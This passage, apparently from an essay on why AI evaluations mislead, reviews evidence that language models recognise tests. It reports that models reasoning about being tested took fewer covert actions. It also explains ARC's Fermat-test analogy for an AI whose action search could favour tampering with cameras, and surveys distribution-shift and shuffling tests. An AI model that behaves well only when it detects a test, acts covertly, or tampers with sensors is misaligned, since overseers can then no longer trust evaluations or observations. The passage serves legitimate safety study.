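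People could probably see many of the differences too. In an earlier comparison that *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reviews, models could tell evaluations from ordinary use, but the best of them did worse than a simple human baseline. At least one difference, however, was unintended. Li and colleagues found that which model had written the replies explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in how test-like the ordinary records seemed, mainly because of the model's style. The effect remained when they replaced up to the last nine messages with new ones.

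A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple probes could separate test prompts from other prompts using the internal values of six open models, with AUCs above 0.7 at the best layer, but probes can't show whether a model uses this information. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes experiments that give more direct evidence. Models that reasoned about being tested took fewer covert actions, and removing this reasoning could make covert actions more common. Some of the good behaviour in those tests therefore depended on recognising the test.

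Developers can check how often a model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate in safety evaluations and real traffic, and finds it similar for most of the evaluations. It also cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Realistic details can't always disguise a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. If so, the task itself shows the model that it is being tested.

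### One result from two mechanisms

A test can also mislead when two different mechanisms produce the same result. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the AI safety group Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example from number theory, the Fermat test for whether a whole number n is prime. The tester picks a random smaller number a, divides aⁿ by n, and passes n if the remainder is a.

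Every prime passes for every a, and so do some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. A number n passes for every a if its prime factors are all different and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each factor p. A prime meets this condition trivially, since its only prime factor is itself. 561 meets it because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16.

Repeating the test with other values of a never shows that 561 is composite. Below one million there are 78,498 primes and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so someone who checked a random sample of the numbers that pass would probably find only primes. But if that person used the same test to search for a prime among the multiples of 3 greater than 3, every number that passed for all values of a would be a Carmichael number, because none of those multiples is prime.

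ARC worries about an AI system that chooses actions by predicting what cameras will show. The predicted pictures might look good because things will go well, or because the action would tamper with the cameras. A search for actions that produce good pictures could then favour tampering, much as the search for multiples of 3 favours Carmichael numbers.

In number theory, the Rabin–Miller test separates the two cases by checking intermediate values in the calculation. The remainder when 2²⁸⁰ is divided by 561 is 1, as it might be if 561 were prime. But the remainder for 2¹⁴⁰ is 67, and if 561 were prime, only a remainder of 1 or 560 could give 1 when squared, so 561 is not prime.

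ARC hopes that something similar is possible for networks, and knew of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms could not be separated efficiently. But the post gives only about a 20 per cent chance of a general result strong enough to rule out tampering. It also notes that people knew the Fermat test for many years before they had a reliable replacement. Finding one mechanism therefore doesn't automatically give someone a way to tell it from another.

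### Tests that need no names

A tester can break the link between a feature and the label without naming the feature. Testing on images from new sites and cameras often does this by accident. Such tests exposed the pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals, and they would expose a model that relied on the faulty pixel. Watermarks that identified an image's source would also stop helping with images from a new source.

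This test misses any feature that the old and new sites share. Two hospitals may use the same scanner or image compression software, and the tester can't know which similarities matter. A fall in accuracy doesn't identify the cause, since a new camera may take blurrier pictures or a new clinic may treat sicker patients. If accuracy doesn't fall, the network may be using a reliable signal that nobody understands.

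A tester can also shuffle part of the input between photographs, as in the test with joined digits and vehicles. In the example with the faulty sensor, accuracy falls from 95 to 50 per cent when the tester shuffles the red value of the affected pixel, but doesn't change when the tester shuffles any other colour value. A 32-by-32 picture has only 3,072 colour values, so a computer can try them all. The same search would find the planted pixels in the one-pixel experiments.

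Shuffling one channel at a time misses features spread over many channels. In the earlier example, a network added up 1,000 faint signals and was right about 94 per cent of the time. Shuffling any one of them would lower its accuracy by about 0.02 percentage points, too little to detect without an enormous number of photographs. Shuffling 500 at once would lower accuracy to about 79 per cent, but the tester would have to find the right 500. Shuffling or blanking out larger parts also produces pictures unlike any the network saw in training, so it may fail because the pictures are strange rather than because it has lost a feature it needs.

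Finally, a tester can train several networks separately and see where they disagree. This doesn't require labels, because if two networks give different answers, at least one must be wrong. On average, two of the ResNet-50 copies disagreed on about 16 per cent of ordinary photographs and 51 per cent of ObjectNet photographs. The higher rate was a clear sign that ObjectNet was different.

This method misses mistakes that the networks share. The copies agreed on 49 per cent of the ObjectNet photographs, but each was right on only about 26 per cent, so they must have agreed on the same wrong answer for at least 23 per cent. D'Amour and colleagues separate failures that vary between copies from structural ones, in which a misleading feature predicts the training labels so well that the most accurate network has to use it. In one of their examples, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied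 on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. Networks with different designs might share fewer mistakes, but in the one-pixel experiment even convolutional networks and vision transformers failed together.
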